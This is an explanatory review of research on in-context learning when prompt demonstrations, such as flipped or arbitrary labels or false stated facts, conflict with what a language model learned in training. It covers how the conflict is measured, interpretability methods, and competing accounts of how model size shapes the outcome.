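# When examples in a prompt contradict what a language model has learned: which one wins, and why

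## What the conflict is and how it is measured

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the text before it. Training on a very large body of writing adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights. The weights then stay fixed, but the model can still pick up a task from the prompt, which is the text a user supplies. For example, if the prompt contains a few film reviews, each followed by "positive" or "negative", and then a new review, the model will usually produce a fitting label. Researchers call this in-context learning, and they call each worked example in the prompt a demonstration. The model's prior is what it would answer from training alone, and it includes the normal meanings of the label words.

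The examples in a prompt usually agree with what the model learned in training, but they can contradict it, as when someone deliberately swaps the labels or writes that the capital of Poland is London. The model's answer then sometimes follows the prompt and sometimes follows its training. Neither is always better, since a user who corrects an outdated fact wants the model to follow the prompt, while a user whose documents contain planted falsehoods wants it to rely on its training.

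### One prompt in three versions

The table shows a short sentiment prompt with three sets of labels. The model has to label the fourth review, called the query.

| | Normal labels | Flipped labels | Unrelated labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A warm and funny film." | positive | negative | foo |
| "Two hours I will never get back." | negative | positive | bar |
| "The whole cast is superb." | positive | negative | foo |
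| "Dull from the first scene." | ? | ? | ? |
| *Answer by the in-context rule* | negative | positive | bar |
| *Answer by the prior* | negative | negative | none |

The in-context rule is the mapping from reviews to labels that the demonstrations follow. With normal labels, the rule and the prior give the same answer, so a correct answer doesn't show which one the model used. With flipped labels, they give opposite answers, so a model that answers "positive" to the dull film has overridden its prior. When the labels are foo and bar, the model can learn which word goes with which kind of review only from the demonstrations. It still needs its training to tell praise from complaint, but the meanings of the label words no longer help it.

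This comparison comes from *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues, 2023). The third condition assumes that the model does not already associate the arbitrary labels with particular classes. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (Kossen, Gal and Rainforth, 2023) tested this by assigning the letters A and B to the classes both ways, and the models learned the two assignments about equally easily.

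Flipped labels follow a consistent rule that contradicts what the label words mean, whereas random labels follow no rule. With more than two labels, there is more than one way to flip them. Jerry Wei and colleagues left their six-label task out of the flipping experiment. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, rotated the labels, so that "entailment" became "neutral", "neutral" became "contradiction" and "contradiction" became "entailment".

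In a fact conflict, a statement in the prompt contradicts a fact that the model has memorized. The usual example comes from *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (Yu, Merullo and Pavlick, 2023), where the prompt contains the statement "The capital of Poland is London" followed by the question "What is the capital of Poland?" The experimenters let the model write a sentence and check it for "London" or "Warsaw".

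In the capitals prompt, the model can copy the whole answer from one sentence. No single flipped review states the flipped rule, so the model has to infer it from several examples and apply it to a new case. Copying alone is not enough there, because both label words appear in the prompt and the model still has to choose between them. A model might therefore handle one conflict and fail the other, so a finding about capitals needs to be tested on flipped labels before anyone extends it to them.

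### Two ways to keep score

Most flipped-label studies report accuracy, but they do not all measure it against the same labels. Jerry Wei and colleagues flipped the labels in the demonstrations but not in the evaluation. A model that follows the flipped rule is then marked wrong, so accuracy below 50% means override, and perfect override scores 0%. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (Wei, Hou and colleagues, 2023), which has the same first author, flipped the evaluation labels too, so perfect override scores 100%. Kossen and colleagues also score against the flipped labels, as does *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025). The same behaviour can therefore appear as a falling curve in one paper and a rising curve in another.

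In a hypothetical test, a model sees flipped demonstrations, labels 100 new reviews, and gives 70 of them the label that the flipped rule requires. Its accuracy is 30% against the true labels and 70% against the flipped ones. The two scores always add up to 100% if every output is one of the two labels. They can reach 0% and 100% only if the model never misreads a review. A model that gets 80% right with normal labels and then reverses every answer scores 20% against the true labels, even though the override is complete.

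When a task has three labels, subtracting the true-label score from 100% doesn't give the flipped-label score, because an answer can match neither label. Krishna Kumar reports both scores for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model further trained to follow instructions, after eight demonstrations. On SST-2, a collection of film-review sentences with two labels, 47.4% of answers matched the true label and 52.6% matched the flipped one. On MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another and has three labels, 58.9% matched the true label, 27.0% matched the flipped one, and 14.1% matched neither.

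The same paper has a worse flaw in its main measure, the "semantic override rate", which can only be zero. It counts an answer only if it matches both the true label and the flipped label. Flipping changes every label, so no answer can match both, and even a model that followed the flipped rule perfectly would score zero. The reported rate of exactly zero therefore doesn't support Krishna Kumar's conclusion that small models cannot flip their labels. The 52.6% is more informative, because normal demonstrations gave 92.5% on the same task. The flipped demonstrations clearly moved the model away from its prior, but they didn't get it to adopt the new rule throughout.

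### The margin

If a model scores near 50%, it may have been nearly undecided on every review, or it may have firmly followed the rule on half of them and the prior on the other half. We can distinguish these cases by looking at the probabilities the model computes for every possible next word.

The margin, the log-probability of one answer minus that of its rival, is the most convenient summary. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, subtract the log-probability of the other label from that of the correct label. On a flipped prompt, they count the label that the demonstrations call for as correct. With natural logarithms, the margin is measured in nats. A margin of zero is a tie, and each nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7, so a two-nat margin makes one answer about seven times as probable as the other. If only these two answers are considered, a margin *m* gives the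 first a probability of 1 / (1 + e^(−*m*)).

Gao and Gao measured flipped-label margins in the Qwen3 family of base models, which have had training in text prediction only. The averages for three of the sizes, converted by the formula, are:

| Model size (parameters) | Average flipped-label margin | Share of probability for the in-context answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | −0.03 nats | 49% |
| 4 billion | +0.35 nats | 59% |
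| 8 billion | +1.05 nats | 74% |

With normal labels the largest of these models averages +6.74 nats, or 99.9%. (The conversion treats the average margin as if it belonged to one typical prompt; averaging the probabilities prompt by prompt can give a somewhat different figure.)

Accuracy discards most of this information because it records only which label is more probable. Suppose that a model favours the true label by 4 nats before it sees any flipped demonstrations and by 0.5 nats afterwards. The probability of the true label has dropped from 98% to 62%, but accuracy is unchanged. One more nat in the same direction would reverse the answer, so the use of accuracy can by itself make a gradual shift look sudden. Kossen and colleagues found a similar problem when they gave Falcon models randomly labelled SST-2 demonstrations. The probabilities of the right labels became clearly worse, but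 only the 40-billion-parameter model lost much accuracy.

Another advantage of margins is that they can be added. Gao and Gao ran each prompt once with normal labels and once with the same two words swapped. The demonstrations favour the in-context answer in both versions, while word meaning favours it in the first and opposes it in the second. Half the sum of the two margins therefore estimates the effect of the demonstrations, and half the difference estimates the effect of word meaning. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the margins were 5.40 and 0.35 nats, which gives about 2.9 for the demonstrations and 2.5 for word meaning. These estimates assume that word meaning has an equally strong effect in both versions, which the calculation cannot test.

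### The parts of a transformer

Several of the disputes concern what happens inside the network, which in nearly all of this work is a transformer. A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "Colosseum", for example, takes four tokens in one Llama model (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). Each token becomes a vector, a long list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers, often a few dozen. Each layer adds its output to the vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total at each token the residual stream.

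A layer has two parts. The first consists of attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens to later ones. A head computes a query at the current token and compares it with a key at each token up to that point. Tokens whose keys match the query better get larger weights, and the weights sum to one. The head then uses these weights to average a second vector from each token, the value, and adds the result to the current token's residual stream. The query and keys therefore determine how much each token contributes, while the values determine what information is moved. Pythia-1.4b, one of the models in the capitals experiments, has 24 layers of 16 heads, 384 in all.

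The other part is the MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, which works on each token separately. Yu and colleagues, drawing on earlier work, treat MLP layers as the store of memorized facts and attention heads as the parts that fetch a fact from the token where it becomes available.

After the last layer, the unembedding turns the residual stream at the last token into a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities. For one-token answers, the difference between two logits equals the margin. Because the residual stream is a sum, researchers can split an answer's logit into contributions from individual heads and MLP layers. In Gao and Gao's accounting, these contributions add up to within 0.05 nats of the model's own logit.

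### Looking inside

Activation patching copies an activation, which is an internal vector, from one run of the model into another. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs. For label conflicts, one could run the normal prompt and save its activations, run the flipped prompt, and then run the flipped prompt again with one head's output replaced by its saved output from the normal prompt. If the answer shifts towards that of the normal prompt, the head's output was sufficient to cause the shift in that setting. Copying in the other direction tests whether the head is necessary to the original behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that the two tests can disagree. If either of two heads can produce the behaviour on its own, restoring one is enough, but disrupting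 only one changes nothing.

Patching finds only parts that respond to the difference between the two prompts, so it misses any part that does the same work in both. The result also depends on how the prompts differ. When Zhang and Nanda looked for the layers behind factual recall in GPT-2 XL, adding random noise to the name of the subject produced a peak two to five times as high as swapping in another name. The margin can also mislead here, because a patch that merely damages the network can lower its confidence in the unwanted answer, which looks like progress towards the wanted one.

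Ablation removes the contribution of one part of a model by overwriting its output with zeros or with its average over many prompts. A large change in the answer shows that the model relied on that part, but doesn't show what information the part supplied. A small change is weak evidence that the part is unimportant, because other attention heads can compensate for its loss. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which such backups restored about 70% of the lost effect. Overwriting with zeros can also put the network into a state that never arises in normal use, so the answer may change for reasons unrelated to the task.

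The logit lens applies the unembedding to the residual stream at a middle layer to get a provisional answer. On the capitals prompt, it might put Warsaw ahead at one layer and London ahead a few layers later. Such a reading shows that the information is present in a form close to the output vocabulary, but not that later layers use it, so *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) pairs logit-lens readings with interventions. If a word is missing from the reading, the network may still hold the information in a form that the unembedding cannot read. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) also reports that the lens is biased, systematically giving some words more probability than the final layer does.

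### Four explanations

Researchers have used these measurements to defend four accounts of which side wins. In the first, the selection account, demonstrations only identify a task that the model already learned in training, so a rule it didn't learn there is unlikely to win. In the second, large models learn the new rule from the demonstrations, while small models keep following the usual meanings of the label words. In the third, the model weighs the demonstrations as evidence against its prior, so enough contrary examples will override the prior. In the fourth, separate heads and layers contribute to different answers, and the answer with the largest total contribution wins.

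## The view that examples only point to a task the model already knows

According to the selection account, a model has already learned many tasks in training, and demonstrations only tell it which of them to do, what the inputs look like and which words to answer with. For example, a model that predicts the text of many film reviews has to tell favourable ones from unfavourable ones, so a few labelled reviews in a prompt can teach it little. Surprisingly, this implies that the labels could be wrong without doing much harm, as long as the prompt still looks like a sentiment task.

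### Random labels do little damage

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, tested this on 16 classification and 10 multiple-choice datasets. They used six language models, ranging from 774 million parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion, and ran each in two ways. The direct method computes the probability of each label given the input, while the channel method computes the probability of the input given each label. Every prompt had 16 demonstrations. In the main experiment, they replaced each demonstration's label with one drawn at random from the task's label set.

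Random labels lowered performance by 0 to 5 points, with an average of 2.6 in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. The loss was smallest, under one point, for MetaICL, a version of GPT-2 with extra training on in-context learning. A further test, on a smaller group of datasets, made every label wrong. MetaICL kept 92% of the benefit of demonstrations in classification, while GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, lost nearly 10 points. Three of the five classification datasets in that group have only two labels, so making every label wrong meant flipping them. The test was therefore partly a flipped-label experiment, and the models mostly kept to the labels' normal meanings.

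If the pairing of reviews and labels contributes so little, the benefit must come from something else in the demonstrations. Replacing the inputs with random sentences from a news corpus lowered most of the models' scores by 3 to 16 points. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points under the direct method, but by at most 2 under the channel method, which doesn't have to produce a label. When the researchers listed only the inputs or only the labels, the models did about as well as with no demonstrations, or worse.

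Min and colleagues concluded that their models did not learn new tasks from the prompt, if learning means capturing the relation between inputs and labels in the demonstrations. The models did learn under a broader definition that includes adapting to the kind of input, the set of labels and the format. The researchers also pointed out a testable consequence, that in-context learning may fail on any task whose input-label relation the model did not already pick up in training.

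### Separating recognition from learning

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, split the question in two. Task recognition is what a model can do from the inputs and the labels without knowing which label belongs to which input. In symbols, a model that only recognises the task satisfies

p(*y* | query, pairs) = p(*y* | query, inputs, labels),

so shuffling the labels among the demonstrations would leave its answer unchanged. Task learning is the ability to pick up a new mapping from the pairs themselves.

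The researchers compared three kinds of prompt on 16 classification datasets, using GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters.

| Labels in the prompt | Ability it should measure | Effect of a larger model | Effect of more demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | both | accuracy rises | accuracy rises, mainly in large models |
| Random | recognition | little change | little change |
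| Abstract (numbers, letters or symbols) | learning | accuracy rises | accuracy rises in large models only |

For the abstract labels, they drew a new assignment of symbols to classes for each prompt, because they had found that models tend to associate even "0" with "negative". They also removed any wording that described the task.

The smallest GPT-3 model scored about 10 points above chance with eight randomly labelled demonstrations, so a model doesn't need to be large to recognize a task. With 16 demonstrations and abstract labels, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models were as accurate as they were with correct labels. The selection account therefore seems to fit small models with short prompts fairly well, but large models with longer prompts much less well.

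However, the measurements don't separate recognition from learning as cleanly as the definitions do. A model that learns from pairs will also learn from pairs with random labels, and it will learn that the labels are noise. The line for random labels could therefore be flat because growing damage from the noise cancels out an improvement in recognition. Pan and colleagues also concede that success with abstract labels might be an advanced form of recognition. A model could recognise that the reviews differ in sentiment and then use the pairs only to find out which symbol stands for praise, which is a single yes-or-no fact when there are two labels.

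Some evidence suggests that the two abilities are distinct. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, tracked both during training and found that they compete, and that stronger competition correlated with worse in-context learning. Other researchers have looked for separate attention heads responsible for each.

### When correct labels matter

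Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, objected that the averages in the random-label experiment hid large differences between tasks. They varied the share of correct labels in 16 demonstrations from 0 to 100% and fitted a straight line to the resulting accuracies. The slope, which they call sensitivity, averaged about 0.31 over 17 datasets in their main set-up. At that slope, accuracy falls by about 31 points when the labels go from all correct to all wrong.

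Their most striking example is a hate-speech dataset, but their full results for GPT-J suggest that it is a poor one.

| GPT-J accuracy | Film reviews (SST-2) | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | 75.5% | 89.5% |
| Correct labels | 90.3% | 80.5% |
| Correct labels, shuffled among the examples | 64.0% | 87.7% |
| Random labels | 53.6% | 64.0% |
| All labels wrong | 49.4% | 14.0% |

On hate speech, accuracy was 66 points lower with all wrong labels than with all correct ones. Shuffling the labels also breaks the pairing between posts and labels, yet it gave a higher score than correct labels did. Shuffling keeps the number of times each label appears. Most posts in this dataset carry the same label, and a model can score 89.5% by giving that label to every post. Making all the labels wrong nearly removes the common label from the prompt, so the drop probably has more to do with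 label frequency than with pairing. The film reviews are better evidence that pairing matters, because shuffling lowered accuracy by 26 points, although the five shuffled runs varied a good deal.

Yoo and colleagues also propose a ratio, the ground-truth label effect ratio, for the share of the benefit of demonstrations that depends on correct labels:

(accuracy with correct labels − accuracy with random labels) / (accuracy with correct labels − accuracy with no demonstrations).

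On SST-2 this comes to about 0.24 for GPT-NeoX, a 20-billion-parameter model. For GPT-J it would be about 2.5, since random labels left the model worse off than no demonstrations, but the researchers cap it at 1. These figures are too noisy to put much weight on the contrast. GPT-NeoX scored 84.9% with random labels and 70.8% with exactly half the labels correct, a 14-point difference between two nearly equivalent conditions, since random labels in a two-label task are also right about half the time.

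The broader patterns look more reliable. Labels mattered least on tasks where the model was barely better than guessing even with correct ones, as one would expect, because accuracy that is already near chance can't fall much. They also mattered less with the channel method and with wordier descriptions of the task. They mattered more as the number of demonstrations grew and as models got larger, up to about 6 billion parameters, after which the effect of size levelled off.

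### Probabilities, private messages and a plateau

Kossen and colleagues repeated the random-label test with LLaMa and Falcon models on nine tasks. After every demonstration, until the input was full, they recorded accuracy and the probability of each label. They drew the random labels from each task's own label distribution, so label frequencies stayed normal on average. The table gives the losses for LLaMa-2-70B, their largest model, at the longest prompts.

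| Task | Demonstrations | Loss in log-likelihood | Loss in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 140 | 0.51 | 34.8 |
| Subjectivity | 79 | 0.53 | 29.8 |
| Financial Phrasebank | 73 | 0.57 | 27.0 |
| Hate Speech | 76 | 0.34 | 28.6 |
| AG News (topics) | 45 | 0.80 | 24.4 |
| MQP (medical question pairs) | 47 | 0.29 | 19.6 |
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 40 | 0.04 | 3.6 |
| RTE (entailment) | 28 | 0.22 | 14.0 |
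| WNLI (pronouns) | 57 | 0.18 | 13.6 |

Log-likelihood here is the average log-probability of the right label. If the logarithms are natural, a drop of 0.51 means the typical probability of the right label fell by about 40%. For this model, unlike the smaller Falcon models, the effect is also visible in accuracy.

Kossen and colleagues suggest four reasons why the 2022 experiment found so little:

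- It didn't measure probabilities, which respond more to random labels than accuracy does.
- It used 16 demonstrations, and the damage grows as the prompt gets longer.
- Only one of its models, GPT-3, had more than 20 billion parameters, and larger models react more.
- Performance on some of its tasks may have been close to guessing.

Pan and colleagues' results support the second and third reasons, and Yoo and colleagues' results support the fourth. Min and colleagues did vary the number of demonstrations, and the loss mostly stayed between 0.8 and 1.6 points. But they used MetaICL and GPT-J for this test, so it is weak evidence about large models.

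The authorship experiment by Kossen and colleagues most directly tests whether a model can learn a relation absent from its training. Two of the researchers took 109 private messages they had sent each other, 58 by one and 51 by the other, and asked models who wrote each one. No model could have seen these messages in training. Always naming the more frequent author would be right about 53% of the time. Every model except Falcon-7B-Instruct did significantly better than guessing, and performance improved with model size. The models may well have had a general idea of what authorship identification involves, but they could only learn the two writers' habits from the prompt.

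The same paper also contains some of the best evidence that training has a lasting influence. With flipped labels, the models scored better than chance against the flipped rule, so they were following it to some extent. But they remained less certain of their answers than with normal labels, and the curves for the two conditions levelled off before they met. The researchers measured uncertainty by entropy, which is zero when a model puts all its probability on one label and 0.69, in natural-log units, when it splits the probability equally between two. On SST-2, after 140 demonstrations, LLaMa-2-70B's entropy was 0.17 higher with flipped labels than with normal ones. The gap for the 7B version was 0.52. On AG News, where the researchers rotated four labels, the 70B model's gap was 1.00 out of a possible 1.39.

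Instructions didn't close the gap. Kossen and colleagues tried telling the models that "negative" meant positive and vice versa, to ignore all prior knowledge, or to flip every answer. This sometimes helped when there were few demonstrations, but the advantage was gone by the time the prompt was full. They infer that more examples would be unlikely to remove the influence of training. That's reasonable because the curves had flattened, but they couldn't test it because LLaMa-2 accepted only 4,096 tokens.

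They also changed the rule partway through a prompt, using equal numbers of normal and flipped demonstrations. The models leaned towards whichever rule came second. If they used the demonstrations only to recognise a sentiment task, the order of the rules should not affect their answers.

### Small models and flipped labels

Krishna Kumar defends a version of the selection account in which the meanings of label words are "semantic anchors" that examples cannot change. The experiments cover eight classification tasks and eight open models of 1 to 12 billion parameters, with at most eight examples per prompt. The semantic override rate was 0% for every model and task, but the measure can only give 0%.

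The ordinary accuracy figures are more useful. For SST-2, subtracting the true-label accuracy from 100% gives:

| Answers matching the flipped label | 1 demonstration | 4 demonstrations | 8 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 21.5% | 33.6% | 62.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.7% | 35.3% | 47.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B (instruction-tuned) | 9.9% | 27.0% | 37.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B (instruction-tuned) | 13.0% | 15.2% | 18.4% |

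The Llama base model classified 90.5% of reviews correctly without examples, but with eight flipped examples it followed the flipped rule on most of them. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that models of this size cannot flip their labels. All four models were still moving towards the flipped rule when the experiment stopped. The prompts also opened with the same instruction to classify each review as POS or NEG even when the labels were flipped, so the examples had to overcome the instruction as well as the model's training.

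One of the other tasks gives the selection account better support. On QQP, where the model has to decide whether two questions mean the same thing, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 40.6% without demonstrations and 78.4% with eight correct ones. With eight *flipped* demonstrations it scored 71.6% against the true labels. Examples with every label wrong raised accuracy by 31 points, which is what one would expect if their main effect was to make clear what the task was. (Some of the gain could also come from a change in how often the model answered "similar".)

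### What would count as learning

Under the strict selection account, the pairing of inputs and labels makes no difference. This seems nearly true for MetaICL and the smallest models in the study by Pan and colleagues, but it is false for LLaMa-2-70B, whose accuracy on film reviews fell by about 35 points when the labels were random.

In a looser form of this view, the model can use the pairs to choose among tasks it already knows. This can account for abstract labels, and even flipped ones, if "sentiment with the labels reversed" counts as a known task. But a defender can add almost any rule to the list of known tasks after seeing the result, so the looser view is testable only if there is some independent way to tell which tasks a model knew beforehand.

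The private messages are the hardest case for this view. Even if the model already had a general method for telling writers apart, as a defender could reply, it would still have to work out from the labelled messages how these two people differ. That is learning even in Min and colleagues' strict sense, because the model captures a relation between inputs and labels that it could not have had before.

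The looser account better explains the difference between flipped and arbitrary labels. In both cases the model needs the same yes-or-no fact about which label stands for praise, so a learner with no preferences would find them equally easy, but Kossen and colleagues found that models learned arbitrary labels faster. This would happen if models find familiar tasks more readily than unfamiliar ones. It would also happen if a model starts with a strong belief about what the words mean and gives it up only gradually. Krishna Kumar's SST-2 results fit the second explanation at least as well, since each increase in the number of flipped examples, from one to four to eight, moved the answers further.

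## The view that large models learn the new rule from the examples

Proponents of the second account accept that small models mostly use examples to recognise a familiar task, but they think a large model, given enough examples, can learn which rule the labels follow and apply it, even if the rule contradicts what the label words mean. Jerry Wei and colleagues provided the first evidence for this in 2023, and most later flipped-label experiments are variations on theirs.

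### Flipping more and more of the labels

The researchers tested five families of models: GPT-3, InstructGPT and Codex from OpenAI, and PaLM and Flan-PaLM from Google. They used seven tasks, six of which had two labels. Each prompt had 16 examples per class, or 32 for a task with two labels, and the models labelled 100 new inputs per task. On the six two-label tasks, the researchers flipped a growing share of the labels in the prompt, from none to all. Flipping half of them makes the labels random.

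With normal labels, the InstructGPT model text-davinci-002 averaged 90.3% accuracy. When every label in the examples was flipped, it scored 22.5% against the true labels. It would have scored 9.7% if it had fully followed the flipped labels, so its accuracy fell about 84% of the way to a complete reversal. Small models' accuracy changed little and often stayed above 50%. The GPT-3 models fell to about 50% but not clearly below it, so the flipped examples cancelled their preference for the labels they had learned but didn't make them adopt the flipped ones.

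Replacing the labels with "foo" and "bar" also hurt small models much more than large ones. On film reviews and three other tasks, even small models beat guessing without many examples. Two harder tasks separated the models by size, here with eight examples per class:

| Task | Close to guessing | Well above guessing |
|---|---|---|
| RTE (entailment) | PaLM-8B, PaLM-62B, the two smaller Codex models | PaLM-540B, the largest Codex model |
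| ETHOS (hate speech) | PaLM-8B, the two smaller Codex models | PaLM-62B, PaLM-540B, the largest Codex model |

Results for text-curie-001, a mid-sized model, show that learning a rule and overriding a prior are different abilities. When the examples labelled film reviews with the unrelated words "foo" and "bar", the model learned which word went with praise and labelled 94% of reviews correctly. But it couldn't learn the flipped rule, in which praise was labelled "negative", and its score there was 74 points lower.

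Even the largest models needed what they had learned in training to learn an arbitrary rule. When Jerry Wei and colleagues replaced every word in the inputs with another, which left the sentences meaningless, PaLM-540B and the largest Codex model did no better than guessing on almost every task.

### Whether size was the cause

The largest GPT-3 model, davinci, has about 175 billion parameters, but Jerry Wei and colleagues count it as "small" because it behaves like the smaller GPT-3 models. Their finding that small models can't override their priors is therefore partly true by definition, because a model's behaviour can decide whether it counts as small.

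The average score for davinci is also hard to interpret. Davinci scored at chance on RTE and QQP, the duplicate-question task, even with normal labels, so these tasks pull its average towards 50% and can't show whether it would follow a reversed rule.

We also can't attribute the difference between davinci and text-davinci-002 to size, because we don't know what else differed between the GPT-3 and InstructGPT families. The researchers declined to use these two families to measure the effect of instruction tuning for the same reason. OpenAI had not published the sizes of the InstructGPT and Codex models, so the researchers assumed that each series was in order of size.

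PaLM is a much better test because its three versions had the same training data and procedure and differed only in size. The larger versions followed flipped labels more, with accuracy falling as low as 31% when every label was flipped. This is good evidence that size matters when training is held constant. However, the researchers describe the trend as weaker in PaLM than in InstructGPT, which is the most quoted comparison. Three sizes (8, 62 and 540 billion parameters) are also too few to show whether the ability appears suddenly or grows gradually. Size alone wasn't sufficient either, since accuracy for the instruction-tuned versions, Flan-PaLM, never fell clearly below 50%.

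Model size alone doesn't explain some of the other results. On SUBJ, a task of classifying sentences as subjective or objective, flipped labels lowered the accuracy of every model, including the smallest, and the researchers couldn't explain why. They also gave the models lists of numbers, labelled according to whether a weighted sum exceeded a hidden threshold. With 16 numbers per list, the largest Codex model beat guessing by 19 points and the smaller ones by at most 9. But all three PaLM models could do the task with lists of up to eight numbers, the longest that fitted in their prompts, and size made little difference. The researchers concluded that something other than size must explain the Codex result.

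### A mathematical model of size

Shi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?*, tried to explain the effect of size by solving a much simpler network exactly. The network has one attention layer without the softmax, and it learns to predict numbers. Each prompt contains *M* inputs *x*ᵢ with labels *y*ᵢ, and a query *q*. The labels follow a linear rule that changes from prompt to prompt. After optimal training, the network computes

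prediction = (1/*M*) Σ *y*ᵢ (*x*ᵢᵀ *U* *q*).

Each label thus counts according to how well its input matches the query, and the matrix *U* determines which features of the inputs affect the match. The paper measures the model's size by the rank of *U*, written *r*, which is the number of independent features the network can use.

They prove that the best network of rank *r* keeps the *r* features that vary most and ignores the rest. If feature *i* has variance λᵢ and each training prompt had *N* examples, the weight on a feature that it keeps is

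*v*ᵢ = *N* / ((*N* + 1)λᵢ + sum of all the variances),

and the weight on every other feature is zero. For example, suppose that there are three features with variances of 4, 1 and 0.25, and that training prompts had 100 examples:

| Feature | Variance | Weight if kept | Reduction in squared error from keeping it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0.24 | 3.91 |
| B | 1 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| C | 0.25 | 3.28 | 0.20 |

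A network of rank 3 keeps all three features, while a network of rank 1 can keep only one. Keeping feature A reduces the error by far the most, because the rules in training are equally likely to use any feature, and so the features that vary most have the largest effect on the labels.

Now suppose the rule in a new prompt depends only on A, with a coefficient of 1, and the prompt has 16 examples. The larger network still uses B and C, which will be slightly correlated with the labels by chance. Its expected squared error is therefore 0.39 higher than the smaller network's when the labels have no noise. Adding noise with a variance of 4 to the labels doubles the difference to 0.78. More generally, when the smaller network already covers every useful feature, the extra error is roughly proportional to the number of extra features times the combined variance of the signal and the noise.

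Shi and colleagues get a similar result for a two-layer network, measuring its size by the number of attention heads. If 2 of 8 features are important, the best small network picks up half as much input noise as the best large one, measured by the noise's expected squared magnitude.

They then tested Llama models of 3 to 70 billion parameters on five two-label tasks, with 16 examples per prompt. As they flipped more labels, the small models' accuracy stayed fairly flat and the large models' accuracy fell, as in the 2023 experiment. They also inserted irrelevant sentences into film reviews and measured attention in the final layer. Llama 2 13B attended mainly to the original review, while the 70B model attended to both the review and the inserted text. This result fits the idea that larger models use more features, but it comes from only two models and doesn't show that the extra attention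 changed their answers.

### A reversed rule is not noise

The theory explains why large models might be more sensitive to *random* labels, but not why they follow *flipped* ones. Shi and colleagues treat a rising share of flipped labels as rising noise. But if each label has a probability *p* of being flipped, the variance this adds is proportional to 4*p*(1 − *p*). It peaks when half the labels are flipped and returns to zero when all of them are, because the labels then consistently follow a different rule.

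In the simple network's formula, reversing the sign of every *y*ᵢ reverses the sign of the prediction, whatever the rank of *U*, so the smallest network would override as completely as the largest. In the two-layer network, the optimal heads come in pairs with opposite weights, which makes the output the same whether or not every label is reversed, so no network would override at all, whatever its size. Neither version therefore predicts a difference between small and large models when every label is flipped, although the experiments on real models found a clear one.

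The linear network has no prior favoring a rule over its reverse, because the two are equally common in its training. In a language model's training text, however, "positive" appears beside praise far more often than beside complaints, so the model starts with a preference for the usual labels. Any explanation of how models handle flipped labels has to account for this preference and how it changes with model size.

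### Newer and smaller models

Gao and Gao tested four sizes of Qwen3 base model with 12 demonstrations per prompt. The table splits the margin, in nats, into the part that follows the demonstrations and the part that follows word meaning, using the sum-and-difference method described earlier.

| Parameters | Effect of demonstrations | Effect of word meaning | Flipped-label margin |
|---|---|---|---|
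| 0.6 billion | 1.07 | 1.10 | −0.03 |
| 1.7 billion | 1.72 | 1.58 | +0.14 |
| 4 billion | 2.87 | 2.52 | +0.35 |
| 8 billion | 3.90 | 2.85 | +1.05 |

I think this is the most informative result on size, because it shows why the balance shifts. Word meaning influenced larger models more strongly, but the influence of the demonstrations grew faster. In the smallest model, the flipped examples had about as much effect as word meaning, and the two nearly cancelled out. The margin rose steadily across the range of sizes, with no size at which the ability suddenly appeared, though the same trend could look abrupt when measured by accuracy.

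In Krishna Kumar's experiments, the larger model followed flipped labels more often within one family, but this pattern did not hold across families. After eight flipped film reviews, Gemma-3-12B gave the flipped label about twice as often as Gemma-3-4B, but the Llama base model, with only 8 billion parameters, gave it more often than either. Unlike the Llama model, the Gemma models were instruction-tuned, so training may account for much of the difference between the Llama and Gemma results.

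*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* reports that even models of about one billion parameters learn flipped labels. It tested versions of Gemma 3, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5, among others, and all of them scored higher with flipped demonstrations than with none. This gain shows that the examples affected the small models, but not that the models adopted the new rule. Because the flipped label counts as correct, a model that normally classifies 80% of reviews correctly would score 20% without demonstrations. If the flipped demonstrations only made it guess at random, its score would still rise to about 50%.

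None of these flipped-label tests used a model with more than 12 billion parameters. They show that a model doesn't need hundreds of billions of parameters to override what it has learned, but we can't infer from them how completely the frontier models of 2026 would follow a flipped rule.

### Longer prompts

A small model might also be able to learn the rule if given more examples. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) examines how behaviour changes as prompts grow, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One of its tasks, taken from *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (Agarwal and colleagues, 2024), is to classify the sentiment of financial news with the labels "positive", "neutral" and "negative" rotated.

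The model eventually gave the rotated labels, but it needed substantially more examples than it did to adopt a persona, such as answering questions as a narcissist would. The personas took fewer than 128 examples. Bigelow and colleagues also found that Llama-3.1-70B adopted personas after only a few examples, much sooner than the smaller models. They didn't test the 70B model on flipped labels, but if the same is true there, part of what looks like an inability in small models is slower learning.

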